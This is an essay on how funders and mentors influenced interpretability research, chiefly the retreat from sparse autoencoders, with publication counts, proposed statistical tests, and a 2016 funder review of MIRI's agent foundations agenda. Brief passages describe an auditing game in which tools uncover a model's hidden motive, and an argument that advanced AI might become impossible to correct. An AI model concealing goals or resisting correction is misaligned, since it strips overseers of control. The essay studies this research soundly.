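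Open Philanthropy was thus rewarding practical tasks and strong baselines almost ten months before the Google DeepMind team recommended them to the whole field. But it still invited ambitious interpretability work, such as breaking down a model's weights (the numbers set by training) instead of the activations they produce. Some researchers had argued that studying activations one layer at a time might never reveal a model's true concepts. Open Philanthropy's staff also thought that making superhuman systems safe would probably take fundamental research toward a more principled theory of how AI systems behave.

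### Where the funder got its opinions

Open Philanthropy said that it had drawn up the list in consultation with technical advisers, but it did not name them anywhere in the guide. Their identities affect whether the call and Nanda's change of mind can be treated as independent. If the advisers included people from Nanda's team or MATS stream, both documents could reflect the same opinion. The agreement would be stronger evidence if the advisers worked elsewhere and had run their own experiments.

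MATS tells prospective fellows on the grantmaking team that they may write a section of a future grant call, and that this normally involves a long literature review and gathering opinions from many people outside the organization. Those people may or may not have formed their opinions independently.

The roles of funder, researcher and mentor also overlap here. Jake Mendel and Max Nadeau, who helped write the 2025 guide, now mentor MATS fellows at Coefficient Giving. Mendel was previously a researcher at Apollo Research, and the guide cites his work on one of the four SAE problems. It also cites work on the failure to find basic concepts led by Bart Bussmann, a fellow in Nanda's stream.

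The same passage also cites researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI, so the case against SAEs did not come from a single critic, even if some of the critics knew one another well. Several had built SAEs and published the flaws they found in their own work, and a careful funder should have taken notice.

Not every prominent researcher endorsed the funder's priorities. When the staff posted the guide on a forum for alignment researchers, one of the people behind MONA, a Google DeepMind training method, welcomed it but was sad to see so little about alignment itself. By alignment, this researcher meant how to build a system that does what its developer intends. The researcher wanted more work on training AI systems under better oversight, and thought academics should attempt it even though much of it would need near-frontier models and yield fewer papers per dollar. Another commenter doubted that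 such work would help much, because AI companies would adopt these methods anyway if they made models more useful.

The exchange, though not about SAEs, shows one advantage of a published call over a private preference. People who disagree with the call can say so before the money is spent. Marks's objections to the probing tests, by contrast, were mostly in private documents.

### What Nanda told applicants

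On February 6, Nanda told applicants for the summer 2025 stream that SAE projects had been the main interest in earlier rounds. Nanda was now less excited about SAEs, thought they were unlikely to be a silver bullet, and expected to diversify "a bit more". Nanda hoped to give a fuller explanation soon.

This was a mild change. Nanda still thought SAEs were cool and was happy to supervise projects on them, and they were the second of six headings in a list of suggested topics. Most of the suggestions under that heading were about measuring or fixing SAEs' flaws. For example, applicants could check whether researchers' interpretations of SAE components were correct, or measure how much the new Matryoshka design helped.

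Under another heading, Nanda asked for projects that beat other methods in a fair comparison on a real task, one that people can define without mentioning interpretability. The list and the grant call both encouraged research on the flaws of SAEs, tests of the assumptions behind them, and practical tasks with strong baselines.

When Nanda next invited applications, in August 2025, he repeated the doubts about complete reverse engineering from the July interview and set a higher bar for basic science. He favored work on high-level properties of models and on applications that demonstrably worked. He described SAEs as a useful tool but said it was easy to waste effort on them when a simpler method would do, and he advised applicants to start with the obvious thing.

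MATS describes Nanda's summer 2026 stream as pragmatic, in line with the Google DeepMind team's December essay. Participants can closely examine a model's internals or simply read and edit its written reasoning. MATS does not mention SAEs in the description.

### How a mentor's preferences reach other people

Because of how Nanda selects applicants, these preferences affect many more people than those who get a place. In the August 2025 round, applicants spent about 12 hours, and at most 20, on an interpretability problem of their choice and submitted a report. About 32 of them would enter a five-week online trial phase, ending with a two-week research sprint in pairs. The best eight or so would then join a 12-week in-person program, where each pair would write a paper and meet Nanda for an hour and a half a week.

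Applicants could choose any problem, and Nanda said surprising ones were welcome. But Nanda also admitted being more excited about applications that matched the stream's interests, and supplied a long list of recommended problems. Applicants therefore had a reason to choose from the list. Everyone who did so spent at least a day or two on a topic Nanda favored, whether or not they got in.

Applicants could also absorb the mentor's outlook through their AI tools. Nanda encouraged them to use AI models as research assistants and prepared a large file of background reading to load into the models, including key papers and some of Nanda's own posts. If applicants loaded the file, the assistant's advice on choosing a project would draw partly on Nanda's selection.

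In the same announcement, Nanda described a supervisor's main role as lending junior researchers "research taste", which includes knowing when to leave a dead end. Nanda argued that people acquire this taste slowly because it takes so long to find out whether a choice was good. This gives beginners a sensible reason to defer to a mentor, but it also makes it hard for them to notice when the mentor is wrong. Five of the eight fellows in the summer 2025 group had little earlier experience of interpretability.

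People who miss the final cut can still work with Nanda or another MATS mentor. In that summer group, five participants who did not get past the trial phase found other MATS mentors through it, and Nanda helped another eight to ten turn their sprint projects into papers. Arthur Conmy, a former fellow who now leads Google DeepMind's applied interpretability team, has a separate MATS stream and interviews sprint participants whom Nanda cannot take. According to MATS, Conmy's stream evaluates interpretability techniques on safety problems and compares them with baselines.

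Conmy's stream gives applicants a second chance with a different mentor, but one who has a similar view of what makes a good project. Other former fellows also now decide what people work on. By August 2025, seven of them were doing interpretability research at leading AI companies and two were leading research teams at the UK's AI Security Institute. They learned from Nanda how to choose projects, though they may have come to disagree with him since.

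### A mentor who drew a different conclusion

Lee Sharkey, whose group had given up on SAEs for theoretical reasons, also runs a MATS stream. Sharkey worked on SAEs as a solution to superposition at the research company Conjecture, then co-founded Apollo Research, and now leads a team at the interpretability company Goodfire. Sharkey notes on the stream's MATS page (*Lee Sharkey*) that most attempts at reverse engineering have relied on sparse dictionary learning, and that this approach has various problems.

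So far this resembles Nanda's view, but Sharkey responded by looking for a better way to reverse-engineer models. The group developed stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), which breaks down a network's weights instead of its activations. Open Philanthropy had suggested this kind of project in its guide. Sharkey considers methods like SPD the most likely to overcome the problems with SAEs, and believes the technique is ready for language models after early trials on toy networks.

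Projects in Sharkey's stream should build on SPD or at least draw on the ideas behind it. Within that limit, Sharkey does not assign directions, because people do better research when they care about the question. The limit is narrower than any in Nanda's announcements, and someone who thought complete reverse engineering was hopeless would have little reason to apply.

Two mentors who both think SAEs are flawed are therefore steering newcomers toward opposite research directions. The Alignment Research Center, a small nonprofit that wants a theoretically grounded way to explain how networks behave, also took MATS fellows in summer 2026, so an applicant who disagreed with Nanda about ambitious research could apply elsewhere in the program.

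This limits how far one mentor's verdict can spread only if the streams are similar in size and applicants consider them equally good. Nanda's record includes more than 30 MATS papers by August 2025, and nearly all his recent fellows publish at a leading conference. That must make his stream unusually attractive to people who want a career in the field. An applicant may choose it because of that record and pick up its research priorities along the way.

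### Other funders and the same short list

A grant call or a mentor's project list would have more influence if other funders used it as a guide, and some evidence suggests that they did. In winter and spring 2024, MATS staff interviewed 31 senior researchers, funders and other prominent people in AI safety about what kinds of researcher the field needed. The staff reported that funders of independent researchers saw plenty of talented applicants but wanted more proposals in relatively few existing directions, and fewer speculative new agendas. They gave Open Philanthropy's grant calls and the agendas of MATS mentors as examples of those directions.

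If that is accurate, a researcher whose topic drops off both lists may also find it harder to get money from other funders, even if those funders have no opinion of the topic. This is one way that funders who look independent on paper could make correlated judgements.

The evidence is thin, however. The interviews were anonymous, and MATS summarized them itself without saying how many funders it had asked. MATS also has an interest in believing that its mentors' agendas are the promising ones. The interviews predate the 2025 call, so they show a general preference for a short list but not whether SAEs should be on it.

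One reader of the MATS report wondered whether a direction with 100 researchers would have run out of easy problems. A co-author replied that the threshold was probably a few orders of magnitude higher, which would mean at least 10,000 people, far more than the whole field had. Less than a year later, Open Philanthropy worried that SAEs, only one part of interpretability, were getting too much attention. Neither the co-author nor Open Philanthropy gave a calculation, so both seem to have judged crowding by impression.

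According to one commenter in an online discussion of MATS, a third to a half of all projects in the winter 2023-24 program were in interpretability. MATS then shifted away from the area, though the commenter was unsure how that happened. The commenter thought the field would be meaningfully worse off if MATS had kept sending strong engineers into interpretability who lacked the skills to judge its usefulness and relied instead on a particular set of senior researchers.

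The estimate is one person's recollection, but it fits with MATS's plan to give interpretability a smaller share after that program. Some newcomers would therefore have moved to other topics a year before anyone at Google DeepMind announced a verdict on SAEs.

### After the 2025 call

The 2025 list seems to have no direct successor, so readers can't compare lists to see how the funder's opinion developed. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving still had the old guide on its website, with a note that the content might be outdated.

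The nearest thing to a new call is Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, launched in September 2026 for people who want to found ambitious AI safety initiatives. According to *Open Thread 451* on the blog Astral Codex Ten, founders can get up to $2 million to develop an idea and up to $20 million to build an organization at scale, or more in exceptional cases. Because the 2025 call was mostly for researchers choosing a project, while Tailwind is for people choosing what organization to start, a topic's place in one is weak evidence of its standing in the other.

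Researchers who wanted money for a single project had other places to apply by then. The UK government announced its Alignment Project in summer 2025, after the deadline for Open Philanthropy's call, and the first awards went to projects in eight countries. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology said a second round would open in summer 2026. Schmidt Sciences, another philanthropic funder, invited proposals until May 2026 for projects of one to three years, with grants that could reach $5 million or more, according to the listing *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)*. A researcher whom Coefficient Giving discouraged could apply to either program, though the evaluators there may have read the same critiques.

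### What the dates allow

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Winter 2023-24 | Interpretability makes up a third to a half of MATS projects, by one estimate; MATS then plans a smaller share |
| April 2024 | Google DeepMind's interpretability team names scaling and understanding SAEs as its main goals |
| February 6, 2025 | Open Philanthropy publishes its call; Nanda tells MATS applicants to expect fewer SAE projects |
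| Later in February 2025 | Kantamneni and colleagues publish the probing paper |
| February 28, 2025 | Applications to Nanda's summer stream close |
| March 26, 2025 | The Google DeepMind team announces that it is deprioritizing SAE research |
| April 15, 2025 | The main deadline for Open Philanthropy's call passes |
| August 2025 | Nanda tells the next applicants of doubts about complete reverse engineering |
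| December 1, 2025 | The Google DeepMind team recommends a pragmatic approach to the whole field |

The two documents of February 6 came before the probing paper and the team's announcement, so those publications can't have prompted them. The documents also appeared on the same day, so neither can be a response to the other's published text. Whatever changed the minds of Nanda and the funder's staff must have happened before that day.

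Published evidence might be enough to explain a later fall in SAE research. By February 2025, anyone could read the papers that Open Philanthropy cited on the flaws of SAEs, and careful readers could have drawn the same conclusion independently. If most researchers would have done so, the fall would involve little or no amplification.

Another possibility is that the funder and the mentor were acting on good evidence slightly before it was published. Nanda was the senior author of the probing paper and presumably knew its main results by February 6. Researchers talk about their results long before they publish them, and the funder's advisers may have heard about these or similar failures elsewhere.

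But people can also pass on opinions without evidence in these conversations. An adviser who had adopted Nanda's view might have told the funder that SAEs were overrated, and the funder's staff might then have treated this as a second opinion. The published documents are consistent with both shared knowledge and amplification, and most likely there was some of each.

The March announcement could not have influenced what applicants to Nanda's summer stream chose to work on, because applications were due almost four weeks earlier. Any applicants who avoided SAEs were responding to the February list, to the papers or to what they had heard.

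### What would tell the explanations apart

Coefficient Giving may already hold the most useful data. Its call was open for 68 days before the main deadline, and the Google DeepMind announcement came on day 48. The funder could count how many of the 300-word applications proposed SAE research before the probing paper, between the paper and the announcement, and after the announcement. A sharp fall only in the last period would suggest that researchers were responding to the verdict rather than to the published evidence.

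That comparison would need care because the announcement came with new experiments, so a fall after it could still be a response to evidence. People who apply just before a deadline may also differ from those who apply early, and some would have started their proposals weeks before. The funder could partly correct for this by checking whether other interpretability topics, which nobody had just criticized, also became less common near the deadline.

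A second source of data is the cut from about 32 people to about eight in Nanda's stream. Those who barely got in and those who barely missed out should have similar abilities and interests. If the first group later did much less SAE research than the second, working with Nanda was probably the cause. A single round is far too small to show this, so MATS would have to combine several. The comparison would also understate Nanda's influence, because both groups had read the same list and gone through the same trial phase.

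The funder could also name the advisers who commented on SAEs, with their permission, and say whether each one relied on their own results. Dated notes would be better than memories, since people who have changed their minds often believe they had doubts all along. Ten advisers who had each seen SAEs fail on a different task would strongly support the funder's view, but ten who had all heard about the same two experiments would add little to the evidence from those experiments.

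All of this would measure influence, but amplification also depends on what independent decision-makers would have done. The closest available comparison is with researchers who had no connection to MATS, Open Philanthropy or Google DeepMind, such as university groups with their own money. If these researchers gave up on SAEs about as quickly as everyone else, the evidence was probably persuasive enough without the help of a few powerful decision-makers. But they could also read the March announcement, so they were not fully independent of it.

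## What researchers did after the verdict

Interpretability researchers as a group did not abandon SAEs after March 2025. The available counts of SAE papers and of people working on SAEs rose that year. That doesn't rule out amplification, because interpretability was growing so quickly that a method could fall out of favor and still gain papers.

### Counting papers

The data set behind the historical funding figures also includes yearly searches of arXiv, the server where most AI researchers post their papers. A combined search for mechanistic interpretability (the attempt to work out what a network computes internally), SAEs and probing found 125 papers in 2023, 257 in 2024 and 657 in 2025. Between 2024 and 2025, the year of the verdict, the number of these papers grew faster than the number of AI safety papers as a whole.

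These figures can't show whether researchers turned against SAEs. The total includes papers on probes, the main rival to SAEs, so it would have stayed the same if everyone writing SAE papers had switched to probes. It also counts a paper criticizing SAEs the same as one improving them. And papers lag behind decisions, so a project that someone chose in late 2024 might appear in mid-2025 and reach a conference in 2026.

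Publication counts also depend on the database searched. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) reports that a search for "mechanistic interpretability" found 23 publications from 2024, less than a tenth of the arXiv figure.

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues at the University of Luxembourg surveyed 138 studies of SAEs, mostly in language models.

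| Year | Interpretability, SAEs and probing | All AI safety papers | SAE studies in the Luxembourg survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 125 | 890 | 1 |
| 2024 | 257 | 2,191 | 18 |
| 2025 | 657 | 3,813 | 53 |
| 2026 | no full-year figure | no full-year figure | 66 (to October 12) |

Lamsiyah and colleagues warn against reading their numbers as a growth curve. They selected studies mainly from large conferences and assigned each one to the year of the version they cite. For example, the paper by Heap and colleagues on networks with random weights has been public since January 2025 but counts toward 2026. A fall in new SAE projects might not show up in such a count for a year or more.

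A breakdown by topic shows that the share of studies mainly about SAE design fell from 28% in 2024 (5 of 18) to 23% in 2025 (12 of 53) and 15% in 2026 (10 of 66). Studies of speech and images rose from 1 in 2025 to 11 in 2026. Without them, the total rose only from 52 to 55.

This looks like a shift from improving SAEs to applying them, which is roughly what the Google DeepMind team had recommended. But the numbers are so small that a few decisions about what to include could have produced the same pattern.

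### Counting people

SAEs were fashionable in 2024. *How the AI safety technical landscape has changed in the last year* compiles researchers' answers about what was new since September 2023. Nanda answered that many of the top teams were focusing on SAEs, which he considered very promising but still unproven.

The *Shallow Review*, an annual list of research agendas in AI safety, gives rough staffing estimates in full-time equivalents. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) estimated 10 to 50 for sparse coding, its name for SAEs and similar methods. The 2025 edition's page on *Sparse Coding* estimated 50 to 100, and its page on the rival approach, *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025), estimated 30 to 60. The second page lists the Google DeepMind team's December essay, so the 2025 edition appeared at least eight months after the team announced that it was moving away from SAEs.

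If the estimates are right, more people were working on SAEs at the end of 2025 than a year earlier, and probably more than were working on pragmatic interpretability. But the reviewers said in 2024 that they were not specialists in most of the topics, used only public information and spent about an hour on each entry. The 2024 and 2025 ranges for sparse coding also meet at 50, so they are consistent with no growth.

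The names changed more clearly than the numbers. In 2024 the reviewers' examples of people working on sparse coding included Nanda, Rajamanoharan and Conmy from Google DeepMind, as well as Sharkey and Marks. By 2025 only Leo Gao remained from the earlier list, and several of the new names were Anthropic researchers. Nanda, Marks and Sharkey were now listed under pragmatic interpretability. The reviewers evidently sorted people loosely, since that list includes Sharkey, whose MATS stream is devoted to reverse engineering, along with Anthropic's chief executive and the philosopher David Chalmers.

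Nanda co-wrote 12 of the 43 outputs on the 2025 sparse coding page. Some of these date from 2024, and others, such as the probing paper, are critiques. If one mentor's collaborators produce more than a quarter of a method's listed output, that output will drop noticeably when they change direction, even if nobody else does. Any measurement of how far the verdict spread has to separate this direct effect from the verdict's influence on other people.

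The same is true of other large teams. Anthropic (2024) reported that its interpretability team had 17 people in April 2024, said this was a significant fraction of the jobs in the area, and planned to keep hiring. As long as Anthropic kept using SAEs, a decline in their use elsewhere might not show up in the totals.

### SAEs as a tool

Google DeepMind itself released a new collection of SAEs on December 19, 2025, less than three weeks after its essay on pragmatic interpretability. According to *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), the company stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than a trillion parameters in total to produce the collection. It believed this was the largest open release of interpretability tools by any AI lab.

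Gemma Scope 2 provides SAEs for every layer of all ten models in the open Gemma 3 family, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It also includes transcoders, which resemble SAEs but imitate what part of a network does to its input instead of rebuilding a single set of activations. The team trained the SAEs with a version of the Matryoshka method, which it had called promising in March, and made separate versions for the chat-tuned models.

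In the post *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the Google DeepMind team repeated that it had deprioritized fundamental SAE research but hoped the SAEs in this release would be useful to other researchers. It recommended them for finding components connected to a behavior or examining directions found by other means. It also said ARENA, a training course for alignment engineers, would update its material to use the new models.

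Google DeepMind clearly deprioritized SAE research without giving a negative verdict on the tool. Its advice discouraged the research, but it also made the research cheaper for everyone else by using its own computing power to train SAEs and releasing them. A university group that could never afford to train SAEs on a model with 27 billion parameters could now download them, and newcomers would still learn to use SAEs in a standard course.

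Anthropic also kept using SAEs. In the June 2026 issue of *Circuits Updates*, members of its interpretability team called SAEs a valuable tool for studying safety-relevant behavior in Anthropic's models. They also described two practical problems: an SAE describes each token separately, so even a short conversation produces thousands of component activations to interpret, and many of these concern uninteresting things such as syntax.

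Researchers in Anthropic's fellowship program tried averaging the activations over a whole turn of the conversation before training the SAE. In one example, an open model said that 95 was the highest number below 100 that did not contain a 9. The ordinary SAE's most active components concerned arithmetic and digits, while the new SAE's most active component concerned wrong answers to number puzzles. In 77% of comparisons, an AI judge found that the new SAE's descriptions covered the turn more completely. But they were worse for picking out a particular turn from a set of ten, succeeding 74% of the time, compared with 95% for the ordinary SAE's descriptions.

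Who did this work bears on how negative verdicts spread. Anthropic was assigning SAE projects to newcomers more than a year after Nanda had told MATS applicants to expect fewer of them. The May issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) also included research on predicting which components will change a model's behavior when altered. In July, *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026), an audit of SAEs, still described them in its abstract as "the standard" for breaking down overlapping representations.

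### Discovering concepts and acting on them

Some researchers settled on a more specific verdict than "SAEs don't work". In *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2026), Peng, Movva and colleagues argue that SAEs may be less effective for acting on concepts researchers already know, but are especially powerful for discovering ones they don't. They say this distinction separates the negative results from the positive ones. Researchers can train a probe for a known concept such as harmful intent, but not for one they haven't thought of.

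Peng and colleagues see uses for discovery in auditing and safety, and in the social and health sciences, where a researcher might want to know what distinguishes two large collections of text.

An earlier version of their paper appeared in mid-2025, at about the time Nanda was publicly making a similar distinction. The two judgements could be correlated, since both parties had the same published results to explain. But the distinction is also fairly obvious to anyone who compares those results, so the agreement is weak evidence that either deferred to the other.

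Lamsiyah and colleagues give much the same practical advice. They recommend starting with a well-tuned probe if the target is known, and considering an SAE when a reusable list of components would help with discovery or with many different questions. They also describe another case where an SAE did worse on a known concept. On a benchmark for making a model answer in a chosen language, a simple method based on differences between average activations scored 84.5, while the SAE version scored 42.3. The two methods used different layers of the model, so the SAE may not explain the whole gap.

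### Natural language autoencoders

In May 2026 Anthropic published a method that keeps the main attraction of SAEs, which is discovery without labels, but drops their fixed list of components. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model. The first writes a short text about a set of activations, and the second tries to rebuild the activations from that text alone. Training rewards the pair for rebuilding them accurately.

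A natural language autoencoder produces text that people can read directly. This text can express any concept, including those an SAE can't identify because they are missing from its list of components.

The reward does not require the text to be true or even readable, so the researchers first trained both copies on summaries of what the model had just read. They then penalized the copy that writes the text for drifting too far from its earlier style. The finished systems recovered 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

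In one case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The explanations suggested that the model kept treating the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers.

Anthropic also tested the method in an auditing game, where an AI auditor has to find the hidden motive behind a model's odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), auditors using the method found the motive 12% to 15% of the time without seeing the training data, compared with less than 3% for auditors using other interpretability tools. Those tools had done well in earlier rounds of the game by leading auditors to the training data.

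The new method still fails most of the time, and its explanations sometimes include invented details. It also needs a lot of compute, because it writes hundreds of tokens for every activation it reads. That rules out checking every word of a long conversation, which probes can do with little compute.

Kantamneni led the 2025 probing paper that found little use for SAEs, and Marks objected to that kind of test. Both helped develop the new method. They were still trying to rebuild activations without labels, as SAE researchers do, so anyone counting only papers with "sparse autoencoder" in the title would wrongly conclude that they had left the approach. Some of the effort once spent on SAEs may therefore have gone into closely related methods, and counting all of it as lost would exaggerate the effect of the verdict.

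### Trained SAEs against random ones

In February 2026, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues published more negative evidence in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They work mostly at Moscow institutions, report no outside funding, and have no apparent connection to Nanda or to Coefficient Giving.

The researchers first tested SAEs on artificial activations, for which they knew the right answer. They made up 3,200 directions, combined about 20 at a time, and gave each SAE 3,200 components to find them with. In the more realistic version of the test, some directions were much rarer than others. Three of the four SAE designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Yet the SAEs accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations, which would normally seem respectable. How accurately an SAE rebuilt the activations was evidently a poor guide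 to whether it had found the right components.

In an easier version, where all the directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, but the similar BatchTopK closely matched only 3 of the 3,200. At least some of the failure therefore comes from particular designs, and better ones might avoid it.

Korznikov and colleagues then turned to real activations from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. They compared ordinary SAEs with three versions that they had prevented from learning properly:

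- a frozen decoder, in which the direction of every component stays random and the SAE learns only when to use it
- a frozen encoder, in which the pattern of inputs that activates each component stays random
- a soft-frozen decoder, in which the directions can move but must stay close to their random starting points

The baselines did about as well as ordinary SAEs on the usual tests. They scored 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability and 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing. On editing one fact, such as which country Paris is in, without disturbing others, they scored slightly higher, with 0.73 against 0.72. If these tests detected real understanding of a model, ordinary SAEs should have scored much higher than the baselines.

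The strongest of these results come from the soft-frozen version, which is less random than it sounds. Its directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points. A direction of length 1 that just meets this limit can still have a learned part of length 0.6, which leaves the SAE considerable room to adapt. Training does improve results on some tests. With completely frozen directions, the reconstruction score fell from 0.85 to 0.58, and the editing score fell from more than 0.7 to about 0.6.

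The probing result is more damaging because, in one setting, completely random directions scored 0.70, as high as trained ones. With tens of thousands of components to choose from, some will match a concept by chance. This weakens earlier evidence for SAEs, but it also makes sparse probing a doubtful way to judge them, much as Marks had argued on other grounds.

Korznikov and colleagues present their findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs and say explicitly that they are not a verdict on the approach. Several of them had published a new SAE design in September 2025, six months after Google DeepMind's announcement, so the announcement had not deterred them from working on SAEs. The machine learning conference ICML accepted both *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* and the paper by Peng and colleagues for 2026, so its reviewers were open to work on either side of the debate.

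One group kept building SAEs and found serious problems through its own experiments, which is some evidence that doubts would have grown even without an influential mentor. The evidence is weaker because the group cites the Google DeepMind results among its reasons for running the tests.

### Leaving before the verdict

Some people gave up on SAEs before anyone influential told them to. In *Why I'm Moving from Mechanistic to Prosaic Interpretability*, Tan (2024) described joining what he called the SAE bandwagon and then leaving it. He published this on December 30, 2024, almost three months before the Google DeepMind announcement.

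Tan had been convinced that SAEs would let researchers understand language models from end to end. He built a tool for viewing circuits made of SAE components (a circuit is a group of components that work together), then worked on extending these circuits during the training phase of Nanda's MATS stream. The work showed some promise, but he mainly concluded that existing SAEs might not be good enough to reveal anything useful about circuits. He later looked for the circuits that make a small Gemma model refuse requests and found little of interest.

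Tan also wrote that his pessimism coincided with growing optimism among other people, which made him feel conflicted about leaving. Since he was not following fashion when he left, his account is good evidence that a newcomer could learn from failed projects, even in the stream of a mentor who was then closely associated with SAEs.

Tan's departure from SAE research is weaker evidence about the method. He said his technical findings were not very good and had not shaped his views much. He thought his biggest problem was lack of motivation, and he also mentioned a shortage of good mentorship. Mentors also influenced what he worked on. He Studied SAEs under Nanda, then left for a MATS stream led by Owain Evans, whose research he had come to admire.

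Published accounts probably overrepresent people who reached their own conclusions, because those who quietly stopped after reading the March announcement would have had less reason to write an essay about it. By contrast, Garriga-Alonso had the impression of hearing from other researchers that SAEs don't work. Garriga-Alonso kept working on them anyway, and in 2026 co-wrote a benchmark that tests them on artificial data.

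### A test with public data

The comparisons that would best isolate a funder's or mentor's influence need private records from Coefficient Giving or MATS. A rougher test needs only published papers. A researcher would collect all interpretability papers since the start of 2024, date each by its first public version, and note whether it develops, uses, criticizes or ignores SAEs. They would then compare the share of papers that develop or use SAEs before and after the verdict, separately for two groups of authors.

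The first group, T, would have ties to the people whose influence is in question: they have written papers with Nanda, attended MATS, or acknowledged money from Open Philanthropy or Coefficient Giving. The other group, U, would have none of these. The estimate is the difference between the two changes:

effect = (T after − T before) − (U after − U before)

Suppose the SAE share falls from 40% to 15% among authors with ties and from 40% to 30% among those without. The effect is −25 − (−10) = −15 percentage points. The 10-point fall among unconnected authors is roughly what the published evidence would have caused without the ties, and amplification may explain the other 15 points among connected authors.

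The comparison should exclude papers from Nanda's own team and current fellows, or at least group them separately. Those researchers' change of direction is the original decision, so counting it would overstate how far the verdict spread. The comparison should also exclude papers first posted between February and about September 2025, because many would have come from projects chosen before the verdict.

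Several biases would remain, and they would not all skew the result the same way. Unconnected authors could still have read the verdict. They may also take longer to finish projects, which would make them look more loyal to SAEs than they are. Checking again a year later would show whether they were only slow. Some connected authors may have taken up SAEs only because of their mentors. Monthly figures for 2024 could help by showing whether the two groups were already diverging before anyone announced a verdict.

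The small number of papers is a more serious limit. With 100 papers in each of the four categories, chance alone could easily produce an apparent effect of almost 20 percentage points, more than the 15 in the example. Halving that margin would take four times as many papers, but the broad arXiv search found only 257 for all of 2024. The test could therefore detect very strong amplification but not a moderate amount.

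Tracking individual researchers might be a more sensitive test. It would show how many of the people who published an SAE paper in 2024 published another in 2026, and whether those with ties to the funder or the mentor dropped out more often. It would also separate experienced researchers who left from newcomers who never started. The newcomers matter at least as much, because grant calls and mentors' project lists mostly reach people who are still choosing a topic.

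## A funder's own review: the case of agent foundations

Google DeepMind's researchers judged SAEs by experimenting with them. In 2016 Open Philanthropy reached a negative verdict on another approach, agent foundations, by asking experts to read the approach's papers. It then published its main reasons and the size of the grant it had decided not to make.

Agent foundations is mathematical research on idealized agents. Its supporters want to get the mathematics right before anyone builds a powerful AI system. The research was based mainly at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000. In *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, Rice and Manheim (2022) rank MIRI's core agenda among the most controversial and ambitious approaches to AI safety.

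Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical safety, tried to reconstruct the case for the agenda in *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work* (Dewey, 2017). In his summary, people may be unable to correct an advanced AI system once it is capable enough, and even a minor mistake in its design could then cause a catastrophe. He took the argument to be that designers should first work out a satisfying account of how such a system should reason and decide, because they will make many mistakes without one. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, broadly agreed with this summary and compared the kind of theory MIRI wanted to the work of Shannon, Turing and Bayes.

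### The 2016 review

MIRI chose five results from the previous 18 months. Four dealt with logical uncertainty, the problem of giving sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to prove or disprove. The fifth was about how a program can reason reliably about programs like itself, which matters if AI systems design their successors. Open Philanthropy asked MIRI to favor work by newer staff because it wanted to know what an additional researcher might contribute. That made sense for deciding whether MIRI should grow, but less so for judging the best work the agenda could produce.

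Four technical advisers wrote the internal reviews: Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic. Two of them read each written paper. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student gave outside opinions. MIRI had not yet written up the fifth result, on logical induction, so it presented the work in person to Christiano and Dewey. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda, and the staff and advisers then discussed it for a day.

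The funder wanted to know whether solving MIRI's problems would make advanced AI safer, and how much progress MIRI had made. The outside academics helped mainly with the second question. For example, the funder asked them to rate how hard it would be for someone else to get similar results, on a scale from a month of a graduate student's time to six months' work by one of a few specialists.

Judging relevance was therefore mostly up to the four advisers, who had all co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that same year. The paper proposed a different agenda based on machine learning. The advisers were among the best-qualified people available, but they probably shared some assumptions about which research was worth doing. Their views still differed, and Christiano, who had thought about these questions the longest, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work.

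The advisers generally doubted that solving MIRI's problems would be crucial for safety. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. Reviewers found most of the papers technically nontrivial but unimpressive. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. It called its conclusion about the work's relevance particularly tentative.

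The paper on self-reasoning programs was an exception. In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), the outside reviewer called it an important milestone and wanted the researchers to continue. One adviser found it about as promising as other proposed safety research. Another thought it was the most impressive MIRI paper they knew of, but still less promising than typical safety research. Their objection, which better mathematics could not have answered, was that advanced AI would probably not reason by proving theorems.

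MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made progress, because they lacked the time for enough discussion. If so, the poor reviews were weak evidence. But if outside experts can't recognize progress, a funder has little to go on except its trust in the researchers. In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*, Soares (2016) nevertheless called the reviews a very valuable record of how experts had responded.

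### A grant sized to send a signal

Open Philanthropy had considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers. It gave $500,000 for one year instead. The verdict limited MIRI's growth but did not threaten its existing work. The grant was about a quarter of MIRI's annual budget, and MIRI expected another $1.6 million to $2 million from other donors that year. MIRI (2016) announced the grant as the largest in its history.

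Staff thought they could make a case for any amount between nothing and $1.5 million a year. They chose the amount that would "most accurately signal our attitude toward MIRI", and they published a long explanation because they expected other donors to be interested. The explanation let donors evaluate some of the reasoning instead of only copying the amount. But it left out the detailed argument against the agenda's relevance, so donors could not check the most important step until Dewey published a version of that argument the following year.

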